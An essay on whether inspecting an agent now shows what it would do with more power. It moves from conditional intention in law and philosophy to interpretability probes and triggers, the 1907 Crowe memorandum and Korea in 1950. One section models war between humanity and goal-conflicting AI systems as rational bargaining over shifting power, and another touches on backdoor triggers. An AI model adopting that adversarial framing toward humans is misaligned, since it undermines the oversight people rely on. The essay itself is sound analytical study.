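# What inspecting an agent now can show about what it would do in other circumstances

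## Present aims, conditional intentions and dispositions

People often have to judge how an agent will act in new circumstances from what they can learn about it today. A board does this when it appoints a chief executive, and a government does it when a neighbouring state grows stronger. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether what a rising state now intends to do shows how it will use power it does not yet have. The same question has come up in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained systems. Interpretability researchers can examine a system far more closely than any diplomat can examine a foreign cabinet. But they may find an aim, a plan or something less definite than either, and these differ greatly in what they show about how the system would act in new circumstances.

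Suppose the deputy head of an engineering firm is trying to win a contract to refit a hospital. That is her present aim, the thing she is trying to bring about now. She has also decided to close the firm's Leeds office if the board makes her head when the founder retires. She has told nobody, but she has worked out the savings and chosen the month. This is a conditional intention, a plan an agent already holds to do something if a stated condition is met. She has never imagined that, a year into the new job, a customer might offer to save the firm from bankruptcy in return for a doctored safety report, so she has no plan to accept or refuse. Still, it is probably true of her today either that she would accept or that she would refuse. This is a disposition, a fact about what an agent would do in a given circumstance, whether or not the agent has ever considered that circumstance.

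All of this may come from one motive, an underlying want that leads an agent to form different intentions in different circumstances. Perhaps the deputy wants above all for the firm to survive. That want leads her to pursue the hospital contract now and will lead her to close Leeds later, and it might lead her to falsify the safety report if refusing would ruin the firm. Someone who interviewed her about the contract would learn her aim and possibly nothing more. A colleague who found her notes on Leeds would learn of that plan. Neither would find out what she would do about the safety report, because she has never worked that out herself.

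### The carjacker's plan

It can seem odd to say that a conditional intention already exists, since its condition may never be met. If the board picks someone else, the deputy will never close anything. The U.S. Supreme Court had to take a position on this in *Holloway v. United States* (1999). François Holloway and an accomplice, Vernon Lennon, stole cars by following drivers until they parked. Lennon then pulled out a gun and threatened to shoot unless the driver handed over the keys. He testified that they planned to take the cars without harming anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". When one victim hesitated, Holloway punched him in the face, but there was no other violence.

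The federal carjacking statute, as amended in 1994, applied to anyone who took a car from another person "by force and violence or by intimidation" and "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Holloway argued that the intent requirement covered only carjackers who meant to hurt the driver whatever the driver did. The trial judge had told the jury that intent can be conditional, and that it was enough if the defendant meant to kill or seriously harm the victims if they refused to give up their cars. The jury convicted Holloway, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Another federal appeals court had already rejected conditional intent under the same statute, so the Supreme Court took the case to resolve the conflict.

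In March 1999 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Holloway by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a person who points a gun at a driver, having decided to shoot if the driver does not comply, has the forbidden intent "at that moment", whether or not the driver then hands over the keys. The majority relied on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organiser pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit work. In the Illinois court's view, the worker's compliance could prevent the shooting without showing that the organiser had never intended it.

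The part of the majority opinion most relevant to inspection concerns bluffing. An empty threat counts as "intimidation" but does not meet the requirement of intent. Suppose two carjackers use the same words and the same gun, one of them is bluffing, and both drivers hand over their keys at once. A bystander could film no difference between them, but only the one who wasn't bluffing has committed this crime, because he planned to carry out his threat if the driver refused. Prosecutors must prove that plan by other means, and in Holloway's case they had unusually good evidence, since Lennon described it in court.

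Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, mainly because he thought the majority's reading did not fit ordinary English. He wrote that nobody with a gravely ill friend says "I intend to go to his funeral next week" without adding "if he dies". Likewise, a carjacker who hopes for an easy theft has an "intent to kill if resisted", which in ordinary usage is not an intent to kill. Scalia also objected that, if conditional intent is enough, a man who buys a little cocaine for himself and tells his wife that they could always resell it in an emergency is guilty of possessing drugs with intent to distribute them. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting separately, found that no legal tradition of counting conditional intent as intent was settled enough to show that Congress had this meaning in mind.

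The dissenters objected to calling the carjacker's plan "intent", not to the claim that he had one. Scalia also raised a deeper objection, that juries would have to decide what a defendant planned to do upon an event "that he himself may not have come to focus upon". If the carjacker never thought about resistance, he had no plan for it, and a jury asking what he *would have* done is asking about a disposition. The majority's test conflates plan and disposition. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant held the intent, and the Court explains this as proof that he would at least have attempted serious harm had the theft required it. Lennon had apparently thought about resistance, and his plan matched his disposition, but the two can differ.

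### What a conditional intention is

Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, starts from an ambiguity in "I will do A if C". It may be a prediction that the speaker will form an intention to do A when C comes about, or it may report an intention she already has, with "do A if C" as its content. Only the second reading gives a genuine conditional intention. When the deputy says "If I become head, I'll want a new finance director", she is probably predicting her future state of mind. "If I become head, I'll close Leeds" has the same grammar but reports a decision. A listener who had only her words might well confuse the two.

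Ferrero holds that a conditional intention is in full force before its condition is met. The deputy already has to take whatever steps she thinks necessary to be ready. She cannot rationally keep the plan if she believes that even the head of the firm could not close the office, and she has to make it consistent with her other plans. If she also means to promise the Leeds staff ten more years of work, she has to give up one of the two plans. Meeting these requirements tends to leave traces that an observer could find, such as a request to see the Leeds lease. But Ferrero allows that some conditional intentions are "practically idle". These require no preparation, so someone who watches only what the agent does will see no sign of them.

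Conditions also differ in whether they make an act possible or limit when the agent is willing to do it. Ferrero takes his examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, where Donna Elvira swears to tear out her betrayer's heart if she finds him and if he does not come back to her. She has to find him to be able to act, while his failure to return is a limit she has chosen. Gaining power is usually a condition of the first kind. The deputy cannot close the Leeds office until she runs the firm, so her promotion is a condition on her ability and not on her will. Strictly, she intends to close the office and is waiting for the means. If she had instead resolved to close it only if the rent went up, the rent would be a limit of her own making. She could then lobby the landlord to keep the rent down without giving up her plan to close the office if it rose. As things are, she could not withdraw her candidacy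 for head and still coherently intend to close the office.

Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, describes the same state as a commitment to a contingency plan. The agent is committed to what she will do if she learns that something relevant to her interests has happened. The matter is still unsettled for her, but she can find out about it without undue burden. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, preferred to identify conditional intentions by their form rather than by the agent's reasons for acting, and Ludwig answered that the reasons for an intention should not be read into its content. The disagreement hardly matters here, because both describe a commitment that the agent has already made. Ludwig's wording also suggests that an agent has no such commitment about a question that has never occurred to her, since she cannot be waiting to learn the answer.

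A half-finished thought is not a conditional intention either. Ferrero imagines Donna Anna, another character in the opera, reasoning about how to avenge her father. She gets as far as "If Don Giovanni killed him, I'll kill Don Giovanni" and then decides to sleep on it. She has not adopted the plan, even if she is very likely to adopt it tomorrow. An inspector who found that sentence in her reasoning would be wrong to report a conditional intention on that basis alone.

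Ferrero thinks that most ordinary intentions carry conditions that the agent never states and may not be thinking of. The deputy would presumably not close the Leeds office in the week after a flood had killed two of its staff. Ferrero counts such a condition as part of her intention if it would affect her conduct or reasoning when something brought it up, though often nobody works out the full list. One could reply that an ordinary intention is not a commitment to act whatever happens, so unstated conditions aren't needed to explain why she would hold off. The deputy has no plan about the doctored safety report, and on either view unstated conditions would not give her one, because they only qualify plans she already has.

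The deputy would sign the report in much the same sense that the glass on her desk would break if she knocked it off. The glass would break because of its structure and the fall. What the deputy would do likewise depends on things that are true of her now (her motive, her habits, how she behaves when frightened) and on the pressures of a situation that has not arisen. "She would do A if C" can therefore be true even if she has no plan about C. She may also be wholly sincere about a plan, such as closing Leeds, and yet lose her nerve on the morning she has to face the staff. Even a complete and honest list of her plans would therefore be a poor guide to what she would do.

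### What interpretability inspects

Nobody can look inside the deputy's mind, but one can look at every number in an artificial neural network, a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many institutions, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a demanding goal for this work. They count a network's decision-making as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it does, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end.

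The numbers come in two kinds. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they determine the network's response to every input. Activations are the numbers computed inside the network while it processes one particular input. A very small network shows the difference. Let it take two positive numbers, *x* and *y*, and compute two intermediate values and an output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 10)

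output = *h*₁ − 5*h*₂

The constants in these formulas, such as the −10 and the −5, are the weights. The values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ on a given run are the activations. For the input (2, 3) the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (8, 6) they are 14 and 4, and the output is −6. An inspector who recorded the activations on a thousand inputs with sums below 10 would find *h*₂ at zero every time. The −5 would still be among the weights but would not affect any of the outputs, so the inspector would reasonably conclude that the network adds two numbers.

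In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) draws a similar distinction between a network's currently active attitudes, which are in its activations, and its dormant ones, which are in its weights.

In the toy network, anyone can read the odd behaviour off the formulas. Large language models have billions of weights, too many to read this way. Trying every input isn't feasible either. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs just twenty pieces long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

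A network's weights also don't come sorted into parts with separate jobs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats them as one long list of numbers with no obvious divisions, and assumes that a typical network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. Its method looks for components that add up to the full set of weights, chosen so that as few as possible matter on each input. Switching off a component that is idle on some input should leave the output for that input unchanged. This is progress towards reading weights directly, but it still depends heavily on examples. If none of the chosen inputs used a mechanism, the components would still include it somewhere, but the switching-off test would not reveal what it does.

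Most interpretability work focuses on activations. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the established methods need activations from running the network, access to its internal states, or both. Studying the weights without running the network is more like reading a program than watching it run. Knowledge of the weights does not easily yield knowledge of the activations, or the reverse. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out, finding a pattern in the activations does not directly reveal which weights produce it or use it later in the computation.

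Researchers often study activations with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as an intention to misbehave, from them. To build one, they collect inputs that they can label (honest and deceptive answers, say), run the network on each, record the activations at some layer and fit the classifier to predict the label. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Sharkey and colleagues list several weaknesses. A probe finds only properties that researchers thought to look for and could define well enough to label. It picks up correlations, so the activations it relies on may play no part in producing the network's behaviour. It may also rely on a pattern that matches the label only by chance in its training examples, so they want researchers to test probes on data unlike their training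 data.

A probe is also limited to a single run, because the activations it reads are produced in that run. Applied to the deputy, it would be very good at detecting what is on her mind during the meeting about the hospital contract. If she thought of the plan for Leeds in that meeting, the probe might detect it. It could not detect her thoughts about the doctored safety report, because she has not had any yet.

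Two more terms describe inputs on which a network may surprise its inspectors. A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour otherwise absent, such as a particular phrase or date, or a sum above 10 in the toy network. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that did not occur in training. A trigger need not be out-of-distribution, because someone who deliberately trains a network to misbehave at a certain phrase has to show it the phrase during training. This resembles the carjacker's plan, with the phrase in place of the driver's resistance. Out-of-distribution inputs are closer to the case of the deputy and the safety report, because training never rewarded or corrected any particular response to them and the network does whatever its weights happen to produce.

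The most ambitious way to close the gap would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network's behaviour has some desired property on every input in a given range. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability was well short of supporting such proofs for large, general systems and any property worth proving. The closest example they could cite was a proof of limits on the accuracy of a one-layer network trained on an artificial task, which had still taken great effort.

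People who misjudge someone like the deputy can usually say that they lacked some of the facts, perhaps because the interview was too short or she kept her notes at home. But the inspectors of a network have all of its weights. Once training is over, the weights determine what the network would do (or the probability of each response, where the system chooses its words partly by chance) on any input, including inputs nobody will think of for years. It is therefore puzzling that inspection could miss anything about what the network would do.

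## Britain and a rising Germany: the Crowe memorandum of 1907

At the start of the twentieth century, British diplomats had to judge what the German Empire would do if it became the strongest power both on the European continent and at sea. Germany had never been in that position, so they had no record of how it behaved there. They relied on despatches, speeches, newspapers and their colleagues' memories, and had nothing like a network's weights to study.

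The best-known attempt came from Eyre Crowe, a Leipzig-born Foreign Office official, who wrote for the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, after two years of tension with Germany. In April 1904 Britain and France had settled their colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale. The German Chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag that Germany had no objection to the agreement and no reason to fear for its interests in Morocco. A year later, while Japan was defeating France's ally Russia, the German government cited those interests and threatened France with war. Britain stood by France, and at a conference at Algeciras in 1906 Germany made the concessions that ended the crisis. In *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, Crowe (1907) asked whether the antagonism between Britain and Germany was temporary or a sign of lasting opposition.

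### Two hypotheses

Crowe started with Prussia's history. In his account, it had grown from a small state into a great power by planned conquest, from Frederick the Great's seizure of Silesia to the taking of Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. Germans now said their country must become a "World Power", much as Frederick had said Prussia must become a great power. Emperor Wilhelm II had declared that Germany's future lay on the water, and the country was building a large navy.

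Crowe also reviewed two decades of Anglo-German disputes over South-West Africa, the Cameroons, Samoa, the Transvaal, China and other places. He found much the same sequence each time. After a hostile German act started the dispute, Britain made a concession to end it. Both sides then declared their friendship restored, but they were soon quarrelling again.

All this might mean that Germany was consciously aiming at hegemony, first in Europe and eventually in the world. Crowe thought this could well be right, but he saw an obvious flaw in it. A government with such a plan would need Britain to suspect nothing until German forces were ready, so it should have been doing everything it could to win British friendship. Instead it had picked fights for twenty years. Crowe also cited an article by Hans Delbrück, the editor of an influential German review, who argued that a German bid for supremacy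 would provoke the kind of coalition that had defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon. Responsible statesmen in Berlin presumably knew this too.

Crowe therefore considered another explanation, that nobody in Berlin had a worked-out policy and that Germany "does not really know what she is driving at". Bismarck, Chancellor until 1890, had probably bullied Britain to drive it into an alliance. His successors had perhaps kept up the bullying because it brought concessions. Crowe compared them to a professional blackmailer, whose demands grow each time the victim pays.

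Crowe formally stated two alternatives. The first was that Germany was definitely aiming at political hegemony and command of the sea, which would threaten its neighbours' independence and eventually Britain's existence. The second was that Germany had no such clear-cut ambition and was for the present using its legitimate influence to promote trade, culture and new interests abroad, "leaving it to an uncertain future to decide" whether great changes in the world might one day give it a larger political role.

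Under the first hypothesis, Germany has an aim and a plan for when it is strong enough. Under the second, its aim is peaceful and it has no such plan, much as the deputy head of the engineering firm has no plan about the doctored safety report. Crowe didn't explain how he got to this tidier second hypothesis from the muddle he had just described, which was neither peaceful nor patient.

Crowe admitted that nobody could choose between the two hypotheses with much certainty, but argued that a British government did not have to. The peaceful scheme might "at any stage merge into the first", and if Germany did reach a dominant position by peaceful growth, it would be as formidable a menace as if it had planned to. The same general policy was therefore right against the danger, "whether actual or contingent". Germany's naval build-up could not settle which hypothesis was true, since under both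 Germany would be wise to build as powerful a fleet as it could afford.

Crowe proposed a fairly mild policy. Britain should not obstruct German trade or the search for coaling stations where no British or allied interest suffered. It should not tell Germany how many ships to build, but should build two for every German one. It should stop making concessions without getting something of equal value in return. Crowe's precedent was France, which had pressed Britain for concessions until 1898. That year the two countries came close to war at Fashoda on the Upper Nile, and Britain refused to yield. French governments then behaved more correctly, and six years later the two countries signed the Entente. Crowe did not want a weak Germany either, because France and Russia might then dominate the continent.

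Much of the argument depends on the policy being this mild. A policy that has only small drawbacks if Germany is harmless, and helps a good deal if it isn't, can be right on both hypotheses. If Britain had been choosing between an alliance with Germany and a war against it, Grey would have needed at least a rough idea of which hypothesis was more likely.

Crowe also goes too far in treating a dominant Germany as an equal menace however it became dominant. A Germany that came to dominate Europe peacefully would have the same means of harming its neighbours as one that did so by conquest, but it would be an equal menace only if it were equally likely to use them. Crowe had little evidence of that beyond Prussian history and the list of quarrels, both of which came from a Germany that was not dominant.

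### The Emperor's character and Sanderson's reply

Grey called the memorandum most valuable and had it sent to the Prime Minister and several other ministers. His junior minister, Lord Fitzmaurice, also praised it, but wondered whether Crowe had taken enough account of the Emperor's "restless and uncertain personal character". Fitzmaurice said there had at least been method in Bismarck's madness, whereas the Emperor was "like a cat in a cupboard" and might jump out anywhere. He added that the whole situation would change in a moment if this personal factor changed and a minister like General Caprivi, Chancellor in the early 1890s, took office. If Fitzmaurice was right, even a perfect account of what Germany wanted in 1907 might soon be out of date.

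Lord Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, objected at much greater length. His successor, Sir Charles Hardinge, gave him a copy of the memorandum and noted with some surprise that Sanderson had "taken up the cudgels for Germany". In a paper of 21 February 1907, Sanderson went through many of Crowe's episodes and disputed either the facts or the slant Crowe gave them.

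One dispute concerned the start of German colonisation in the 1880s. Crowe had accused Bismarck of deceiving the British ambassador, Lord Ampthill, about Germany's colonial ambitions. As Sanderson remembered it, Bismarck had really opposed colonies, because he thought they would weaken the army that kept France in check. Then the colonial movement became too strong for him in parliament, so he changed sides and told Ampthill. Crowe wrote in the margin that he could hardly find a better word than deception. Bismarck had later claimed to have explained his views in a despatch. The German government had published it, but nobody had delivered it to the British.

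Fitzmaurice thought this quarrel was largely about the word "deceived". People might say a man deceived his friend if he set out on one course, led the friend to take on liabilities because of it, and then suddenly reversed himself. They might say the same if he lied about an existing fact to get money. The first man could at most be sued, but the second could go to prison. In Fitzmaurice's view, Sanderson took Bismarck for the first man and Crowe took him for the second. Someone who could read Bismarck's mind at the outset would have detected a fraud but not a later reversal, because Bismarck would not yet have changed his mind.

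Sanderson also saw Germany differently. It had been a great power for only 35 years, after half a century of frustrated longing for unity, and it had powerful, discontented neighbours on both sides, so he thought some arrogance and scheming were to be expected. He added that to a foreigner reading the British press, the British Empire must look like a giant sprawling over the globe "with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near.

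He expected Germany to keep wanting overseas possessions but to pursue them less offensively over time, as public opinion increasingly restrained it. Crowe noted in the margin that nobody could yet observe such a tendency and that it would be imprudent to plan on it.

Crowe and Sanderson knew much the same history and disagreed about what sort of country Germany was, but they agreed on most of the policy. Both would have let Germany expand where no important British interest suffered, and neither would have made concessions without getting something in return. This supports Crowe's claim that Britain did not have to choose between the hypotheses. But Sanderson also warned that it would be a misfortune if Germans came to believe that Britain would block them wherever they tried to expand. A government that prepares for the worse hypothesis may help to make it true. What Germany would do when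 stronger depended partly on how other countries treated it in the meantime, so it was not simply a fact about Germany in 1907.

In one short-term forecast, Crowe reported an impression that Germany, after its disappointment at Algeciras, would "think twice" before causing any fresh disagreement. In 1911 the German government sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir and set off another crisis.

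The larger question was never properly tested. Britain and Germany went to war in August 1914, when Germany dominated neither Europe nor the sea, and Germany lost. The closest thing to a test came in March 1918, when Germany, having defeated Russia, forced it to give up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces at Brest-Litovsk. This seems to count against the peaceful hypothesis, but only weakly, because how a government acts in the fourth year of a world war is a poor guide to how it would act if it had grown dominant through trade.

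During the war, discussion of the memorandum left out the peaceful hypothesis. In March 1917, Lord Robert Cecil told the House of Commons that the still-secret memorandum dealt with German policy and "the grave dangers with which it threatened this country" (Hansard, 1917).

### What scholars mean by a state's intentions

Political scientists who took up the general problem first had to define intentions. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and added that these are usually not specific, well-developed plans. The definition therefore includes more than conditional intentions. But it covers only what a state expects of itself, and Jervis allowed that a state may not know how it will act. A German cabinet, for example, could have sincerely expected to stay peaceful and been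 wrong.

Jervis focused more on the people doing the judging. Decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. This can be rational, since nobody can revise a well-supported theory for every awkward fact. But evidence about intentions nearly always allows several readings. Jervis compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye, when a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can produce the same pattern on the retina. Crowe had a similar problem with German shipbuilding, which he expected under both hypotheses.

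Winston Churchill was right about Nazi Germany in the 1930s and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but according to Jervis, Churchill fitted ambiguous information to his existing view in much the same way as Chamberlain did. Likewise, the fact that war came does not show that Crowe's method was better than Sanderson's.

The political scientist Charles Glaser separates a state's motives from its intentions. One state may want only to be safe, while another, which Glaser calls greedy, wants territory for its own sake. Neither motive determines what the state will do. A frightened state may plan to attack a neighbour before the neighbour grows stronger. A greedy state may plan to stay at peace for a decade because it would lose a war. Crowe and Sanderson disagreed mostly about motive. Sanderson thought Germany was more insecure and touchy than greedy, but an insecure Germany could still be dangerous.

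Sebastian Rosato doubts that states can discover one another's intentions at all. His *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives others a reliable basis for judging its intentions. A shorter version of the argument, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, from International Security, defines intentions as a state's plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people in a great power know these plans, and they have strong reasons to keep them secret or lie about them.

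Rosato treats this as the smaller difficulty. A state's current intentions are its present plans, and its future intentions are the plans it will have after it rethinks them. A spy who had read every paper in Berlin in 1907 would have known Germany's current intentions but could only have guessed at its future ones. New leaders may arrive with new ideas, or the same leaders may reconsider because power has shifted, a technology has appeared or an ally has changed sides. Fitzmaurice had made much the same point with his examples of the cat and General Caprivi.

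A future intention in this sense is a plan that does not exist yet, although the disposition to form it may already exist. In 1907 even the German Empire's disposition was not fully settled, because nobody knew who would be Chancellor ten years later.

Writers on China's rise still use "intentions" inconsistently, to mean aspirations, motives, preferences, objectives, goals or grand strategy. Some of them also fail to distinguish what a state wants from how it plans to get it, although a government can pursue a modest end by violent means. A state may also accept the existing order on one issue and want to change it on another, in which case there is no single answer to whether its intentions are peaceful.

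In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in the journal that had published his article. Each had earlier defended a kind of inference that Rosato rejects. Glaser and Kydd had argued that a state that only wants security can show it through restraint, for instance by buying mainly defensive weapons, when a greedy state would have to give up too much to do the same. Haas had argued that leaders see less threat in states that share their ideology. Owen had explained peace between liberal states partly by the trust they place in one another.

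Rosato's objections to such inferences are largely historical. Great powers have rarely disarmed far enough to prove anything, because doing so might leave them open to attack. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In the First World War, Germany, which Rosato counts as a liberal power, fought four other liberal powers. Motives are also hard to establish, even with archives and hindsight. According to the International Security brief, scholars who have both still disagree about whether Imperial Germany sought security or hegemony. In *Intentions in great power politics*, Rosato (2021) later applied the argument to cases from the Bismarck era to the end of the Cold War.

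These examples are good evidence that a government can seldom be *confident* of another's intentions, but much weaker evidence that it should not revise its estimate when the other government shows restraint. How confident it needs to be depends on what it could lose, and a simple model of bargaining shows how.

### Why an honest promise may not be enough

Crowe allowed that the German statesmen who denied any hostile design might be perfectly honest, but he wrote that their assurances might still be "incapable" of fulfilment. Scholars now call one version of this worry the commitment problem. A party that will grow stronger cannot bind itself now to terms it will later be able to change. James Fearon made this one of his explanations of war in 1995, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006.

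Both worked with the bargaining model of war, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* In this model, two sides dispute a stock of resources, and a war would destroy some of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

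Sides that understand this may still fight, for two main reasons. They may disagree about who would win, so that no split satisfies both. Or they may agree about everything but be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. The second reason matters most when power is shifting.

Let a declining state and a rising state dispute a good worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 later. War costs each side 0.1 a period, and a war now settles who holds the good in both periods. For the declining state,

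war now = 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4.

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get now is the whole good, worth 1. In the second period it could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so the rising state need not leave it more than that. Hence

peace = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 at most.

The declining state does better to attack, even though the rising state has offered everything it has to offer today.

Both states would be better off avoiding the war. The rising state can expect only 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.2 from it, whereas a split of 0.75 to 0.25 in both periods would give the declining state 1.5 and the rising state 0.5. But once the rising state is strong, it could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 0.25. Even if the rising state sincerely promises now to keep to the split, the declining state knows that nothing will hold its rival to that promise later.

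Now suppose there is some chance, *q*, that the rising state would still leave its rival 0.6 when it is stronger, although it could get away with leaving 0.2. Then

peace = 1 + 0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 1.2 + 0.4*q*,

and this is at least as good as war when *q* is 0.5 or more.

With these numbers, the declining state needs only even odds of restraint, not the confidence that Rosato says is out of reach. The threshold changes greatly with other numbers. If war cost 0.2 a period, war would be worth 1.2 and peace 1.1 + 0.5*q*, so a one-in-five chance of restraint would be enough. If war cost 0.1 again but the rising state offered only 0.8 of the good now, restraint would have to be certain (*q* = 1). Evidence too weak to satisfy Rosato could therefore prevent a war in some situations but not in others.

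Learning the rising state's present aim helps only to the extent that it changes *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.4 and the declining state then learns for certain that its rival's present aim is peaceful. A rival that would stay restrained when strong has a peaceful aim now. But a rival that would grab everything once it could may also have a peaceful aim now, because it would probably lose a war today and may not have thought beyond that. If every grasping rival would be peaceful while weak, the discovery leaves *q* at 0.4 and the declining state should still attack.

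If half of the grasping rivals would already have an aggressive aim, the discovery raises *q* to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57, and peace becomes the better choice. If only a fifth of them would, *q* rises to about 0.45, which is not enough. Inspecting a rival's present aim is therefore more useful the more differently the two kinds of rival think before they are strong. In Crowe's second hypothesis, Germany has a peaceful aim and leaves the rest to an uncertain future, so Grey would have learned rather little about *q* by confirming it.

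Crowe wanted Britain to respond to Germany with warships and firmness, and Britain was not considering an attack in 1907. The example fits the outbreak of war in 1914 better, though the countries' roles are different. Goldstein reports one view that Germany was then the declining state and fought to stop Russia from growing stronger.

Real shifts of power also vary in size and speed, while the example has only one sudden jump. Fearon argued in 1996 that rational states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift by adjusting the terms as they go. A rising state that is content with the existing order, perhaps because it trades profitably with its rival, may also have less reason to rewrite the terms. That would raise *q* even if no one read its cabinet's secret papers.

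### When the rising party is an AI

Goldstein applies the model to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems that have goals at odds with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people. The argument excludes vastly stronger systems, because they would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. Goldstein assumes that both sides act rationally and considers three main causes of war. Better interpretability would affect each cause differently.

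Inspecting AI systems would help most with disagreement about who would win a war between them and humans. Goldstein thinks this disagreement is unusually likely, partly because AI capabilities are so hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Researchers have little insight into how trained systems will pursue their goals, and the systems may behave in surprising ways outside test conditions. Goldstein's remedies for this cause of war include interpretability research, better measurement, war games and AI systems that analyse evidence more as people do. Interpretability would be used here mainly to learn what a system *can* do, which would help both sides agree on the odds even if nobody learned anything about what the system would do after winning.

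It would help much less with what Goldstein calls missing focal points, which make wars harder to limit. Human enemies often stop at a conspicuous line, such as a river, a shoreline or the first use of poison gas, because each expects the other to stop there too. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so they need a line that both can recognise without negotiating.

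AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AI systems sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory and separating civilian systems from military ones. Reading an AI's internals might show whether it recognised a line that humans had in mind, but it would not create one if none existed.

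The third cause is the shift of power itself. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI systems, but does not list interpretability as a remedy for this cause. This fits the model, in which even complete knowledge of the rising party does not prevent war if it shows that the party would take more once it could. But the model also allows inspection to do more than Goldstein proposes. If inspectors could establish that a system would restrain itself when it was stronger, *q* would rise and the reason for striking first might disappear. They would have to find out what the system would do with power it has never had, since a peaceful present aim, or even a sincere promise, would not be enough.

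How an AI gains power matters too. Much of the growth that Goldstein expects comes from training on more data with more computing power, which either changes a network's weights or produces a new network. Inspectors who understood today's system perfectly would then understand only the predecessor of the more powerful one, as if they had studied Bismarck to learn about Bülow. An AI can also gain power without retraining, for instance when people give it money to spend or put it in charge of other machines. Its weights then stay the same, so inspectors who study them now would at least be studying the system that will hold the power.

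## The American decision to fight in Korea in 1950

The British officials who argued over Germany in 1907 never saw its secret plans, and several of the men who made German policy had gone by 1914. In Korea, President Harry Truman and his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, refused to promise the South American protection, and months later the same two men took the United States to war to defend it. A spy who had read every American planning paper in May 1950 would have understood the policy accurately, but would probably still have been wrong about the most important question, whether the United States would fight for South Korea.

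### The plans

The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945. By the end of 1948, Kim Il Sung led a Communist government in the north and Syngman Rhee led an American-backed one in the south. American officials wanted to bring their troops home without losing the country, so they planned to train and equip South Korean forces to handle "any but an overt act of aggression". Those forces were not meant to face an open invasion alone.

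State Department officials reviewed this policy in the National Security Council's *The Position of the United States with Respect to Korea* (1949) and compared three courses. Abandoning South Korea might do irreparable damage to American prestige in the Far East. Guaranteeing its independence, by force if necessary, might draw the United States into a major war in which the Soviet Union had almost all the natural advantages. The officials preferred a middle course of giving South Korea money, weapons and training. They also cited the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who saw "little strategic interest" in keeping troops and bases in Korea. Truman approved a policy on these lines in March 1949, according to *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002). The occupation troops left at the end of June.

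Acheson (1950) described the policy publicly in *Crisis in Asia*, a speech to the National Press Club in Washington on 12 January. He drew a "defensive perimeter" from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines, and said the United States would defend it. He left out South Korea and Taiwan. He said that nobody could guarantee other areas in the Pacific against attack, and that if an attack came, "initial reliance must be on the people attacked" and then on the commitments of other countries under the United Nations Charter. Later in the speech he said that to stop helping South Korea halfway would be "utter defeatism and utter madness", but he meant economic aid, which Congress was reluctant to approve.

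### Six days in June

The North Korean army invaded early on 25 June 1950, Korean time. The American ambassador's first report reached the State Department at 9:26 p.m. on 24 June, Washington time, according to Korean War Online's *The United States and the United Nations React*. Acheson recalled in a speech printed in the Department of State Bulletin that by eleven he had discussed it with Truman on the phone. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that at 3 a.m. an American diplomat called the UN Secretary-General to ask for an immediate meeting of the Security Council. On 27 June Truman announced that he had ordered American air and sea forces to support the South Koreans. Three days later he committed ground troops.

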